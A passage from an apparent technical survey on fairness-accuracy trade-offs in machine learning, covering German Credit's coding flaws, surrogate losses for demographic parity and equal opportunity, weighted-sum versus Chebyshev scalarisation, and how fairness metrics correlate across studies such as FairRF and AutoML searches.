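The error has affected a lot of research. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites a survey in which German Credit is the third most used fairness dataset, after Adult and COMPAS. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that, years after the correction, many studies were still extracting sex from the variable, and calls such experiments "noisy at best". Age is a possible alternative to sex. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) suggests dividing borrowers into young and old, which avoids the coding error,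 but the sample is still small.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes bad credits as heavily oversampled, which means that far fewer than 30% of the bank's borrowers defaulted. This proportion affects accuracy but not true and false positive rates. The baseline approves about 88% of repayers and refuses about 48% of defaulters. If, hypothetically, 95% of borrowers repaid, its accuracy would be 86%, while approving everybody would be 95% accurate. The baseline would then no longer be on the Pareto front for accuracy and statistical parity.

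The data also cover only people who received a loan, between 1973 and 1975. They don't show whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid, though a lender's model has to decide about such people too. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) address this problem in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. For accuracy and statistical parity, they work out which fronts are possible across all patterns of missing outcomes consistent with the data. If the current algorithm cannot be on any of these fronts, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. However, their method needs the characteristics of the refused applicants, which German Credit does not include.

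## When training optimises a stand-in for the fairness metric

NSGA-II can minimise a fairness gap computed by counting decisions, but most neural networks and logistic regressions learn by gradient descent. At each step, gradient descent calculates how an objective would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a demographic parity gap. Suppose a model approves every applicant with a score of 0 or more. Raising one applicant's score from −3.0 to −2.9 changes no decision, so the gap stays the same and its slope is zero. At the few points where a decision flips, the gap jumps and has no slope. Accuracy has the same problem because it also counts decisions.

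A selection rate is the average of a step function, which is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for refused ones. Training replaces the step with a surrogate, a function that has a useful slope. According to *SLIDE* (2022), one of the most popular surrogates is the hinge function, max(0, 1 + score). *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, for equalised odds on the Adult dataset.

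A paper may present a Pareto front for accuracy and demographic parity even though training optimised surrogates for them. Training can discard a model that belongs on that front because the model scores badly on the surrogates.

### How far a surrogate can be from the gap

Suppose groups A and B have four applicants each. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 in A, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in B, so the model approves three people in A and one in B.

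| Function averaged over each group | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function (the selection rate) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The score itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid of 5 × score | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Using the score itself as the surrogate gives a gap of zero when the true gap is 0.50, because one applicant far from the cut-off offsets the other three in the same group. The sigmoid reduces this effect by limiting each applicant's contribution to between 0 and 1. The steeper sigmoid comes close to the true gap, but its slope at a score of −3 is only 0.0000015, compared with 0.045 for the ordinary sigmoid. A very accurate surrogate therefore brings back the original problem of slopes too small to guide training.

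*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that unbounded surrogates, such as the score itself, tend to differ more from the true gap than bounded ones, such as the sigmoid. Some theorems guarantee a small gap if the surrogate is small enough. However, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) points out that the experiments accompanying one such theorem only added the surrogate to the loss as a penalty, which does not ensure that the surrogate becomes small enough.

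### Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient method

Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, build a whole front from surrogates. Their model is a logistic regression, which gives each person a score φ, a weighted sum of features plus a constant. They replace accuracy and the demographic parity gap, which they call disparate impact, with two smooth functions:

- Logistic loss: the average of log(1 + exp(−yφ)), where y is 1 for a positive outcome and −1 for a negative one.
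- Squared covariance: the square of the average of (a − ā)φ, where a is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group and ā is the average of a.

The covariance equals ā(1 − ā) times the difference between the groups' average scores, so it is the surrogate from the second row of the table. Unlike the true gap, it depends on the size of the scores. Halving all the weights and the constant halves every score and changes no decision, but it reduces the squared covariance by three quarters. The logistic loss usually changes too, so two models that make identical decisions can be separate points on the surrogate front.

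Each update of the model has three steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records and use it to estimate the gradient of each objective.
2. Find the weighted average of the gradients that has the shortest length, using non-negative weights that add up to 1.
3. Move the model's weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose the model has two weights, and the gradients are (1, 2) for the loss and (1, −1) for the squared covariance. Moving against the loss gradient alone would lower the loss but raise the squared covariance. The shortest average is ⅓ × (1, 2) + ⅔ × (1, −1) = (1, 0), and moving against it lowers both objectives at the same rate. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest average is zero. No small change to the weights then improves both objectives, and the weights stay the same.

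To build the front, Liu and Vicente start with a list of five random models. In each round they add slightly altered copies, run several series of updates from every model on the list, and then remove every model that another one dominates. Because the batches are random, series that start from the same model end with different models. The search stops when the list has more than 1,500 models or a series of updates exceeds 1,000 steps. They use the surrogates to judge dominance throughout, and measure accuracy and the true gap only when they evaluate the final models.

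On the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, almost eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The squared covariance rose with the true gap on this dataset, so it was a reasonable stand-in for it.

The surrogate was less reliable for equal opportunity on COMPAS, where not reoffending is the positive outcome. For this metric, it measures how far scores fall below the cut-off, using only people with a positive outcome whom the model wrongly classifies as negative. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the most accurate model labelled 35% of Black defendants and 17.5% of white defendants as future reoffenders. The model with zero covariance should have equalised these rates, but they were still 28% and 23%.

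Liu and Vicente suggest that there were too few records to approximate the covariance well, but the formula itself may be the cause. It averages the shortfalls over everybody in a group, although equal opportunity concerns only those with a positive outcome. Zero covariance therefore equalises the share of each group with a positive outcome multiplied by the average shortfall among those people. In their data, 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants did not reoffend, so at zero covariance the average shortfall among those who did not reoffend must be 1.28 times as large for Black defendants. The ratio of the two error rates, 28% to 23%, is similar at 1.22. If this is the explanation, more records would not close the gap.

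### A conflict that two-objective fronts hide

Liu and Vicente then optimised the logistic loss and both fairness surrogates together on COMPAS. They compared the two surrogates at different levels of accuracy:

- At low accuracy, a single model minimised both, as giving everybody the same positive score would.
- At high accuracy, the two surrogates rose and fell together.
- In a band of medium accuracy, there was a small Pareto front between them, so reducing one meant increasing the other.

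A two-objective front can hide a conflict between fairness metrics. Suppose two invented models, D and E, have the same logistic loss. D scores 0.02 for demographic parity and 0.05 for equal opportunity, while E scores 0.03 and 0.02, and lower values are better. D dominates E when the objectives are loss and demographic parity, but E dominates D when equal opportunity replaces demographic parity. Each front therefore includes only one of the two models, and neither plot shows the conflict. With all three objectives, both models stay on the front and the conflict is visible.

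The equal opportunity gap is one component of the demographic parity gap, so Liu and Vicente expect the two metrics to agree at high accuracy. But the other components can cancel it, as they do for the mixed rule in the three-band lending example.

The size of the conflict in the medium band is uncertain. Liu and Vicente plot it in units of the surrogates, give no figure for the true gaps, and used the same defendants for training and testing. The base rates built into the equal opportunity surrogate could also have shifted or enlarged the band. In another three-objective run, on the Adult dataset, they found no conflict between demographic parity for gender and demographic parity for race.

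### Explicit thresholds on Adult Income

Wilms and Heitz tested how close the multi-gradient method comes to the best front for accuracy and demographic parity. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 Adult records, without gender as a feature, to estimate each person's probability of a high income. They then applied 100 × 100 pairs of cut-offs, one for women and one for men, to the other 40,222 records and kept the non-dominated pairs. For comparison, they ran Liu and Vicente's code with its original settings on the same split.

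The front from explicit thresholds clearly dominated the one from the multi-gradient method. The thresholds use gender and Liu and Vicente's models do not, but Wilms and Heitz point out that this cannot explain the whole difference. The multi-gradient method was still less accurate at the most accurate end of the fronts, where the best cut-off is 0.5 for both groups and knowing a person's gender gives no advantage.

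Imperfect optimisation is the most likely reason at that end. Both methods fit a linear score to the same features, and minimising the logistic loss alone would give an ordinary logistic regression. Choosing the best of 10,000 combinations on the test records slightly favours the thresholds, but the test set is large enough that the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is only about 0.2 percentage points.

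Wilms and Heitz compared the decisions by sorting people into 25 bins by estimated probability and calculating the share in each bin who received a positive decision. This share jumps from zero to one at the cut-off for the explicit thresholds, but rises gradually for the multi-gradient method. The method's scores rank some people differently from the logistic regression, so people in the same bin can get different decisions even though the decisions are not random.

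At a demographic parity gap of 0.05, the multi-gradient method had in effect lowered the cut-off for one group and raised it for the other, as the theorem on optimal thresholds predicts. The method had no access to gender, but other features can reveal it, such as the relationship variable (husband or wife) in the Adult dataset. It only approximated separate cut-offs for the two groups, so the lack of access to gender may explain part of the loss in accuracy at this point on the front.

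Wilms and Heitz expect other methods that search for the best trade-offs to imitate group-specific thresholds too, although they call their single observation anecdotal. They suggest that such imitation would make the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination harder to draw.

### A loss designed for equal accuracy

In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing a loss that matches the fairness metric. Their metric is the difference in accuracy between two groups, which the German Credit study called overall accuracy equality. Their loss, Group Accuracy Parity (GAP), is the squared difference between the groups' weighted cross-entropies. Cross-entropy here is the logistic loss, and the weighting makes errors on the rarer label count more.

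One of their two datasets, Davidson, has 24,783 tweets, which an automatic classifier divides by dialect into African American English and Standard American English. The other, Wilds, has online comments about women or men. They tested a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, a pretrained language model. When trained only for accuracy on Davidson, all three were between 5.9 and 6.9 percentage points more accurate on tweets in Standard American English than on those in African American English.

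They then compared GAP with two earlier fairness losses. CLA aims to equalise false negative rates. ADV aims to equalise false positive rates by training the classifier against a second network, the adversary. The results below are for BERT, but Gupta and colleagues report that their findings also hold for the other two architectures.

| Training loss | Davidson: accuracy | Davidson: accuracy gap | Wilds: accuracy | Wilds: accuracy gap |
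|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 88.84% | 5.88 | 84.68% | 3.88 |
| With GAP | 87.32% | 0.09 | 84.38% | 0.28 |
| With CLA | 87.57% | 0.95 | 84.43% | 1.82 |
| With ADV | 86.27% | 2.36 | 83.61% | 1.26 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that optimising the metric of interest directly is better than optimising a surrogate. Their results do not isolate that effect, because CLA and ADV are designed for different fairness metrics. A model trained for equal false negative rates may do worse on equal accuracy even if its surrogate is excellent. A better test would compare two losses designed for equal accuracy, or also report the gaps in false negative and false positive rates.

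GAP is itself a surrogate, although Gupta and colleagues claim a one-to-one correspondence with the accuracy gap. Suppose each group has ten toxic posts. In one group, the model gives every post a 0.60 probability of being toxic, so it classifies all ten correctly. In the other, it gives nine posts a probability of 0.73 and one a probability of 0.10, so it gets nine right. The average cross-entropy is about 0.51 in both groups, so GAP is almost zero, but the accuracies are 100% and 90%.

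GAP would also be zero for a useless model with equal losses in both groups, so training needs an accuracy term. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) includes this term in its loss.

Gupta and colleagues also traced the trade-off between accuracy and each fairness loss. They used a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, to produce a classifier for any setting α between 0 (fairness only) and 1 (accuracy only). This took about 260 minutes for five settings, whereas training five separate classifiers would have taken 500. Each cell below gives the accuracy on Davidson, followed by the accuracy gap.

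| α | GAP | CLA | ADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 88.5%, 4.2 | 88.6%, 5.0 | 88.2%, 4.7 |
| 0.50 | 88.1%, 2.7 | 88.3%, 3.7 | 87.4%, 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 87.7%, 1.2 | 87.9%, 2.4 | 86.8%, 2.7 |
| 0 | 87.3%, 0.1 | 87.6%, 0.9 | 86.3%, 2.4 |

GAP has the smallest gap at every α, so Gupta and colleagues judge its trade-off the best. But the losses have different scales, so equal values of α are not comparable across them. No GAP model in the table dominates a CLA model, or vice versa. The two sets alternate along nearly the same front, with GAP further towards the fair end at each α. ADV is clearly worse, since a GAP model dominates each of its four models.

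On Wilds, GAP had an advantage over CLA at the fair end. Both reached 84.4% accuracy at α = 0, but the gap was 0.3 percentage points with GAP and 1.8 with CLA. The benefit of the better-matched loss therefore depended on the dataset.

### Weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarisation

The setting α is the weight in the sum α × accuracy loss + (1 − α) × fairness loss. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observe that almost all methods that enforce fairness during training minimise such a weighted sum. This form of scalarisation can miss part of the front, however finely one varies the weight.

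Three rules from the lending example, all on the front for accuracy and equal opportunity, illustrate the problem. The table scores them with a weight of 0.4 on error and 0.6 on the gap.

| Approved in A | Approved in B | Error | Equal opportunity gap | Weighted sum | Chebyshev value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | Top two bands | 0.255 | 0.111 | 0.169 | 0.067 |
| Top two bands | Everybody | 0.375 | 0.060 | 0.186 | 0.048 |
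| Everybody | Everybody | 0.435 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.072 |

The rule in the middle row has the highest weighted sum, and no other weight makes it the lowest. It beats the rule above it only if the weight on error is below 0.30, and the rule below it only if that weight is above 0.50. On a plot, the middle rule lies in a dent in the front, on the worse side of the straight line between the other two, so minimising a weighted sum always selects one of those two.

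Chebyshev scalarisation minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls instead of their sum:

max{w × (error − lowest error), (1 − w) × (gap − lowest gap)}.

For the middle rule, the shortfalls are 0.375 − 0.255 = 0.120 in error and 0.060 in the gap. With w = 0.4, the weighted values are 0.048 and 0.036, so the Chebyshev value is 0.048, the lowest of the three. The middle rule has the lowest value for any w between 0.25 and 0.48. Wei and Niethammer note that this method can reach each model on a front of any shape with some choice of weights. Another model can still dominate a solution by tying with it on one objective and beating it on the other, so the results need a final check for dominance.

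According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), weighted sums are sufficient to find the Pareto front when the set of achievable objective values, together with all values worse than these, is convex. Choosing between rules at random can make this set convex. If the lender used the first rule with a probability of one third and approved everybody otherwise, the expected error would be 0.375 and the gap 0.037, a combination that dominates the middle rule.

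The condition also holds if the objectives are convex functions of the model's weights and the weights can take any value. Liu and Vicente's logistic loss and squared covariance satisfy this, so their surrogate front has no dents. The front for accuracy and the true gap may still have dents, and a model in one of them may not be on the surrogate front, in which case even Chebyshev scalarisation of the surrogates would not recover it.

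The difference between the two scalarisations can be large. *SURF* (2026) compares them using evenly spaced weights on two standard test problems with curved, non-convex fronts. It reports that weighted sums found only two distinct solutions, the ends of the front, while Chebyshev scalarisation found 16. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a fairness problem with three policies on the front, where the weighted sum misses the one with the highest value.

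Results with neural networks are less clear. Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks on each of three prediction tasks, using 15 weights and 100 splits of the data. Their fairness measure estimates the effect of group membership on the predictions, giving most weight to people whose features are common in both groups. In training, they used a surrogate that applies this measure to the network's internal values, either in the last hidden layer or in all hidden layers. The table shows how many networks were non-dominated on test data for two of the tasks.

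| Method | Adult, gender | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, last hidden layer | 44 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, all hidden layers | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 13 | 27 |

The first two rows have the same scalarisation and final metrics, so the difference between them comes from the surrogate. The adversarial method in the third row differs in both scalarisation and fairness objective, so its result can't be used to compare weighted sums with Chebyshev scalarisation. The number of models on a front is a weak measure of its quality, since a front of 13 models could dominate one of 44. Wei and Niethammer found that many weights gave almost identical networks, and that Chebyshev scalarisation often produced dominated ones. They attribute the dominated networks mainly to imperfect training.

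### Different fronts from the same surrogates

In one comparison, Liu and Vicente change only the optimisation method. The alternative method minimises the same logistic loss while keeping the covariance below a limit, and repeats this for a series of evenly spaced limits. Both surrogates are convex, so in theory the two methods can find the same front.

70% to 80% of the models from the alternative method were dominated by others, and Liu and Vicente removed them before comparing the fronts. Across 40 datasets, half of them synthetic and half drawn from Adult, the remaining models were slightly less likely to be dominated than those from the multi-gradient method. The multi-gradient fronts were more evenly spread and did better on hypervolume.

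These differences arose without any change of metric. If a study produces one front using a weighted sum with a demographic parity surrogate, and another using Chebyshev scalarisation with an equal opportunity surrogate, the difference in hypervolume cannot be attributed to the metrics. Running both methods on both pairs of objectives would show how much of the difference comes from the method, and scoring all the models by accuracy and the true fairness gaps would put the results on the same scale.

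## Searches aimed at one set of metrics and judged by others

The choice of objective pair would matter less if a search on one pair also found models that do well on other metrics. d'Alosio and colleagues provide evidence on this with FairRF, a search that optimises accuracy and the demographic parity gap. They judge its models on five performance metrics and three fairness metrics in 11 scenarios, eight with one sensitive attribute and three with two, such as race and sex. They compare FairRF with 26 alternatives, from ordinary classifiers to methods for reducing bias.

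The study leaves other objectives to future work, so it measures how far gains transfer to other metrics, but not whether optimising those metrics directly would have done better.

One of the performance metrics is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between decisions and true outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 for perfect decisions, about 0 for random ones and −1 if every decision is wrong. Model A from the first lending example scores 0.50. Approving everybody scores 0 by convention.

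### Gains on metrics that FairRF did not optimise

The table averages the results over the eight scenarios with one sensitive attribute. FairRF returns a whole front of models, so its figures are also averaged over that front. The random search chooses from the same model settings and training-data changes as FairRF.

| | FairRF | Random search | Tuned random forest | Tuned logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
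| Demographic parity gap | 0.104 | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.169 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.134 |
| Average odds gap | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.131 |

FairRF's gaps are 24%, 24% and 29% smaller than those of the tuned random forest. The two metrics it did not optimise therefore improved at least as much as the one it did. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 0.789 against 0.781, as was its average MCC, at 0.433 against 0.420.

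d'Alosio and colleagues report larger improvements over logistic regression: 63% for demographic parity, 115% for equal opportunity and 104% for average odds. They divide each difference by FairRF's own gap. As shares of the logistic regression's gaps, the reductions are 39%, 53% and 51%.

The averages hide some exceptions:

- On Adult, with sex as the attribute, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.191 to 0.164, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.080 to 0.094. The average odds gap fell slightly, which implies that the false positive rates moved closer together. Three quarters of the people in Adult have a negative outcome, so false positives affect selection rates more than true positives do.
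- On Bank Marketing, the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.126 to 0.137.
- On COMPAS, with race as the attribute, the demographic parity gap stayed at 0.150 while the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.095 to 0.080. That gain cannot come from a smaller demographic parity gap.
- On COMPAS, with sex as the attribute, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.117 to 0.040. This one scenario accounts for nearly half of the total improvement on that metric.

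Part of the benefit also comes from the search space rather than the objectives. The random search achieved about two fifths of FairRF's improvement in demographic parity and a third of its improvement in equal opportunity, probably because both methods flip the sensitive attribute for some people in the training data. Flipping it for half the people in the data turns the attribute into noise, so the model can no longer use it to score one group lower. If that group's scores rise, so do its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. The gaps in these rates then shrink, provided the group was behind on all three.

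The evidence on other performance metrics is weaker. d'Alosio and colleagues report that FairRF lowers recall and F1, and suggest that this is a normal trade-off for fairness. But every ordinary classifier in their results has recall equal to its accuracy, which happens when recall is averaged over both outcomes in proportion to their frequency. FairRF's figures appear to use a different average. The random search seems to use the same average as FairRF, and FairRF does no worse than it: recall is 0.689 for both, and F1 is 0.704 for FairRF and 0.701 for the random search.

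Specialised methods still had an advantage on some metrics. d'Alosio and colleagues pooled the models from all methods and counted how many from each were on the joint Pareto front. When the fairness metric was average odds, a method that adjusts a random forest's decisions to equalise the odds did best. When it was demographic parity, reweighing did best. This method gives training examples weights that break the link between group and outcome. No method clearly led on equal opportunity.

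For the scenarios with two attributes, fairness was measured as the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups, and also as an average over subgroups. FairRF had more models on the joint front than FairHOME, a method designed for such subgroups, under every combination of metrics. However, FairRF returns several models per run, so it has more chances to place one there. The printed formula for the average is also only the mean selection rate of the subgroups, so a model that refused everybody would score well.

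### One averaged objective for a whole pipeline

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, optimise several metrics at once by averaging them. Their AutoML software builds a machine learning pipeline automatically, using a genetic algorithm to choose the training records, features, data transformations, model type and model settings. They ran it with two objectives, one for performance only and the other for both performance and fairness.

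The performance term averages MCC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the true positive rate. The fairness term averages the demographic parity gap, the equalised odds gap and ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area. To calculate ABROCA for two groups, one draws each group's ROC curve and measures the total area between the curves:

ABROCA = ∫ |TPR₁(f) − TPR₂(f)| df, for false positive rates f from 0 to 1.

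In the three-band lending example, ABROCA is 0.047. The areas under the two curves differ by only 0.016, because the curves cross and their differences partly cancel. ABROCA describes the score and does not depend on the cut-offs, so it is 0.047 under all 16 rules, while the demographic parity gap ranges from 0 to 1.

The combined objective gives performance a weight of 0.8 and fairness 0.2. Written out, the search minimises

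0.2 × (1 − MCC) + 0.4 × (1 − TPR) + 0.067 × (demographic parity gap + equalised odds gap + ABROCA).

Averaging gives the metrics unequal influence. The true positive rate counts six times as much as any one fairness metric. It also counts twice as much as MCC, because rescaling halves MCC's range.

Simões and Correia ran both versions on three datasets, with 30 random seeds and five splits of the data, and allowed 30 minutes per search. They calculated each fairness metric as the difference between the highest and lowest values among the subgroups formed by every combination of the sensitive attributes. The table shows how the results changed when the objective included fairness.

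| | Adult | Credit card default | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | −4.2% | −30.3% | −28.5% |
| Equalised odds gap | −1.4% | −25.6% | −13.3% |
| ABROCA | +7.6% | −3.8% | +5.1% |
| MCC | −3.8% | −20.4% | −11.8% |
| True positive rate | −4.9% | −28.6% | −19.0% |

The pipelines also became simpler. They used 36% less data on average, with 35% fewer records and 15% fewer features, and more of them used logistic regression instead of large tree ensembles. The proportions of the sensitive groups in the selected records stayed almost the same, so the selection did not improve fairness by rebalancing the groups. Simões and Correia suggest that training on fewer examples may explain part of the loss in performance.

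They summarise the result as a 14.5% improvement in fairness for a 9.4% loss in performance. Plain averages of the changes in the table instead give a 10.5% improvement across the three fairness metrics and a 14.8% loss across the two performance metrics, so by this calculation the loss was larger than the gain.

### What the average hides

The fairness average improved on all three datasets, but ABROCA got worse on Adult and Bank Marketing. This can happen because a fall of 0.05 in one gap cancels a rise of 0.05 in another when they are averaged. On those two datasets, a user who cares about how well the scores rank people within each group would have been better off with the performance-only search. On the credit card data, the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps sometimes moved in opposite directions during the search. Each run returns a single pipeline rather than a Pareto front,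 so the user cannot choose a different balance afterwards.

The gaps may have shrunk largely because the models predicted fewer positive outcomes. If a model's selection rate falls by 29% in every subgroup, the demographic parity gap also falls by 29%, although the ratios between the subgroups stay the same. On the credit card data, the true positive rate fell by 29%, the demographic parity gap by 30% and the equalised odds gap by 26%. On Adult, neither the true positive rate nor the gaps fell much. Simões and Correia included the true positive rate to stop the search from selecting models that achieve fairness by predicting negative outcomes for everybody, but the search may still have selected models that narrow the gaps by predicting fewer positive outcomes.

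The equalised odds gap on Adult stayed close to its maximum of 1, at 0.99 without the fairness term and 0.97 with it. Tiny subgroups probably caused this. The smallest race category makes up 0.8% of the records, the smallest age category 7.4% and women 33%. If these attributes were independent, the smallest subgroup would have about ten members in the whole dataset and two in each test set. A true positive rate calculated from one or two people is usually 0 or 1, whatever the model. A third of the fairness term was therefore close to constant and did little to guide the search.

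In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found that such measurement problems can reverse a conclusion. In 5 of 14 cases with a large initial gap, adjusting the thresholds for each group appeared not to help. All five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data.

The average also obscures whether the search succeeded by its own standard. Putting the reported averages into the combined objective, where lower is better, gives these values:

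| Search | Adult | Credit card default | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Performance and fairness | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

On all three datasets, the search that ignored fairness did better on the combined objective than the search that optimised that objective. This resembles the negative contrasts on COMPAS. The second search may have fitted noise in its validation data, where the subgroups are also small. Or the experiments may have used a different weight from the printed one. If fairness had a weight of 0.8, the fairness-aware pipelines would be clearly better on two datasets and about level on Adult. Until this is resolved, the results are weak evidence of what the printed objective achieves.

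### Which fairness metrics move together

Averaging several metrics is unnecessary if they all measure the same thing. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) checked for this overlap among 26 classifier metrics on seven datasets. They trained a logistic regression and two fairness-aware alternatives on 25 splits of each dataset, then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of metrics. Grouping metrics with strong positive or negative correlations gave seven clusters.

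The demographic parity gap, the differences in true and false positive rates, and the signed average odds difference were in one cluster, and differences in the false discovery rate (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) were in another. Majumder and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of fairness that matters and testing one metric per cluster.

Their results also show that reducing the gaps in one cluster can widen those in another. On COMPAS, reweighing cut the demographic parity gap from 0.264 to 0.049 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.273 to 0.004, but raised the difference in false discovery rates from 0.040 to 0.138.

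An identity in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains this pattern. In any group,

positive predictive value × selection rate = true positive rate × base rate,

because both sides give the share of the group who are approved and would repay. If two groups have the same selection rate and the same true positive rate, their positive predictive values must differ in proportion to their base rates. This is why the selected young workers in the mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues would default so much more often, although both gaps were zero.

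Later studies confirm the agreement within the large cluster, with some limits. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods for reducing bias to 32 tasks and measured how each metric changed. Across the 256 results, the changes in the demographic parity, equal opportunity and average odds gaps were positively correlated. The methods tended to lower the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of the privileged group and raise all three for the other group. The same mechanism probably explains the transfer in FairRF.

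*FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports the results of a method that adjusted the thresholds to satisfy one criterion on US census income data. Here the equalised odds gap is the larger of the two differences.

| Gap | No adjustment | Demographic parity enforced | Equalised odds enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.18 | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.17 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| False positive rate | 0.083 | 0.13 | 0.024 |
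| Equalised odds | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.080 |
| Predictive parity | 0.057 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Enforcing demographic parity worked well for equal opportunity, about as well as enforcing equalised odds. It worked poorly for equalised odds because the groups' false positive rates moved apart, although Majumder and colleagues had put these metrics in one cluster. The predictive parity gap more than quadrupled. The error rate was 0.22 or 0.23 in every column, so a user who looked only at error and demographic parity would have missed these side effects.

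### When one metric can stand in for others

In *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021), Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh propose choosing a few representative metrics for a given dataset and model type. They train 1,000 models at a time on samples with random proportions of each group and outcome, then calculate the correlations between 16 fairness metrics. They cluster each representative with the metrics whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold. A practitioner then reduces only the gaps between groups on the representative metrics. In their experiments, this usually reduced the gaps on correlated metrics too, but could increase the gaps on uncorrelated ones.

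They also state a guarantee that if two metrics have a correlation of r, reducing the first by some amount reduces the second by r times that amount. This treats the correlation as a slope, but even if the relationship is linear, the slope is r multiplied by the ratio of the second metric's standard deviation to the first's. If r is 0.8 and the second metric's standard deviation is a quarter of the first's, reducing the first by 0.10 goes with an average reduction of 0.02 in the second, not the 0.08 implied by the guarantee. A correlation across models trained on random samples also doesn't determine what a particular intervention will do.

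Two fairness metrics can also be highly correlated and still give different Pareto fronts. Across the 16 lending rules, the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps have a correlation of 0.90. Much of this comes from rules that no lender would consider, such as approving everybody in group A and nobody in group B, which has a gap of 1 on both metrics. Among the four rules on the front for accuracy and equal opportunity, the correlation is only 0.60, and optimising demographic parity instead would lose two of them. The correlation over all models mostly reflects models that do badly on both metrics, while the front depends on differences among the good models.

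Results can also depend on whether a metric keeps the sign of a gap or takes its absolute value. Majumder and colleagues found that the signed and absolute versions of the average odds difference belong to different clusters. Two signed gaps can fall together and still reach zero at different points. Under the mixed rule, for example, the selection rates are equal, but the true positive rate is already 0.111 higher in group B. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, so the absolute gaps in the two rates are always identical. Anahideh and colleagues warn that reducing the equal opportunity gap increases the gap in false negative rates, and vice versa, because they found a strong negative correlation between the two, which can only come from keeping the signs.

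Correlations between metrics also depend on the model and its cut-off. Anahideh and colleagues found weaker correlations for neural networks than for simpler models. *FairFLRep* (2025), which repairs trained neural networks, reports that improving one fairness metric worsened others more in a large image network than in a small one. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) varied the cut-off of a single model. At high cut-offs, the gap in false positive rates approached 0 while the gap in false negative rates approached 1.

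Optimising one metric in place of several is therefore reasonable if their absolute gaps shrink together among models accurate enough to use, under the same kind of search and on similar data. Chen and colleagues come closer to testing this than a correlation across random models does, because they measure changes after an intervention. Robertson and colleagues come closer still, because they compare whole searches.

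Someone who cares about only one metric may still benefit from including another. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) varied the weights on measures of individual fairness and fairness between subgroups. In a few cases, including COMPAS, both measures were worse when all the weight was on subgroup fairness than when some remained on individual fairness.

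## Replacing accuracy with profit and error rates with welfare

The metrics in the searches so far count decisions and errors, whatever each decision is worth to the lender or the applicant. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, put a value on each outcome and search for the best trade-offs between those values. (The lead author is not the Gupta of the toxic speech study.)

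### Three parties and their utilities

The framework has three parties. As in the exact fronts, the decision-maker (here a lender) and the decision subjects (here loan applicants) each have their own utilities. The lender wants to maximise profit, and a group's welfare is the average utility of its applicants. The third party, a social planner such as a regulator, scores how welfare is distributed between groups.

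The two objectives are the lender's profit and one of two welfare scores. The planner either minimises the gap in welfare between the groups (the egalitarian score) or maximises the welfare of the worst-off group (the Rawlsian score, named after the philosopher John Rawls).

For loans, Gupta and colleagues take the value of each outcome to the applicant from *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022). A loan that the applicant repays is worth +10. A default is worth −5, because it leaves the applicant in debt. Refusing somebody who would have repaid is worth −1, since they can probably borrow elsewhere, and refusing somebody who would have defaulted is worth 0. For an applicant with repayment probability p, approval is therefore worth 11p − 5(1 − p) more than refusal, which is positive when p is above 0.31.

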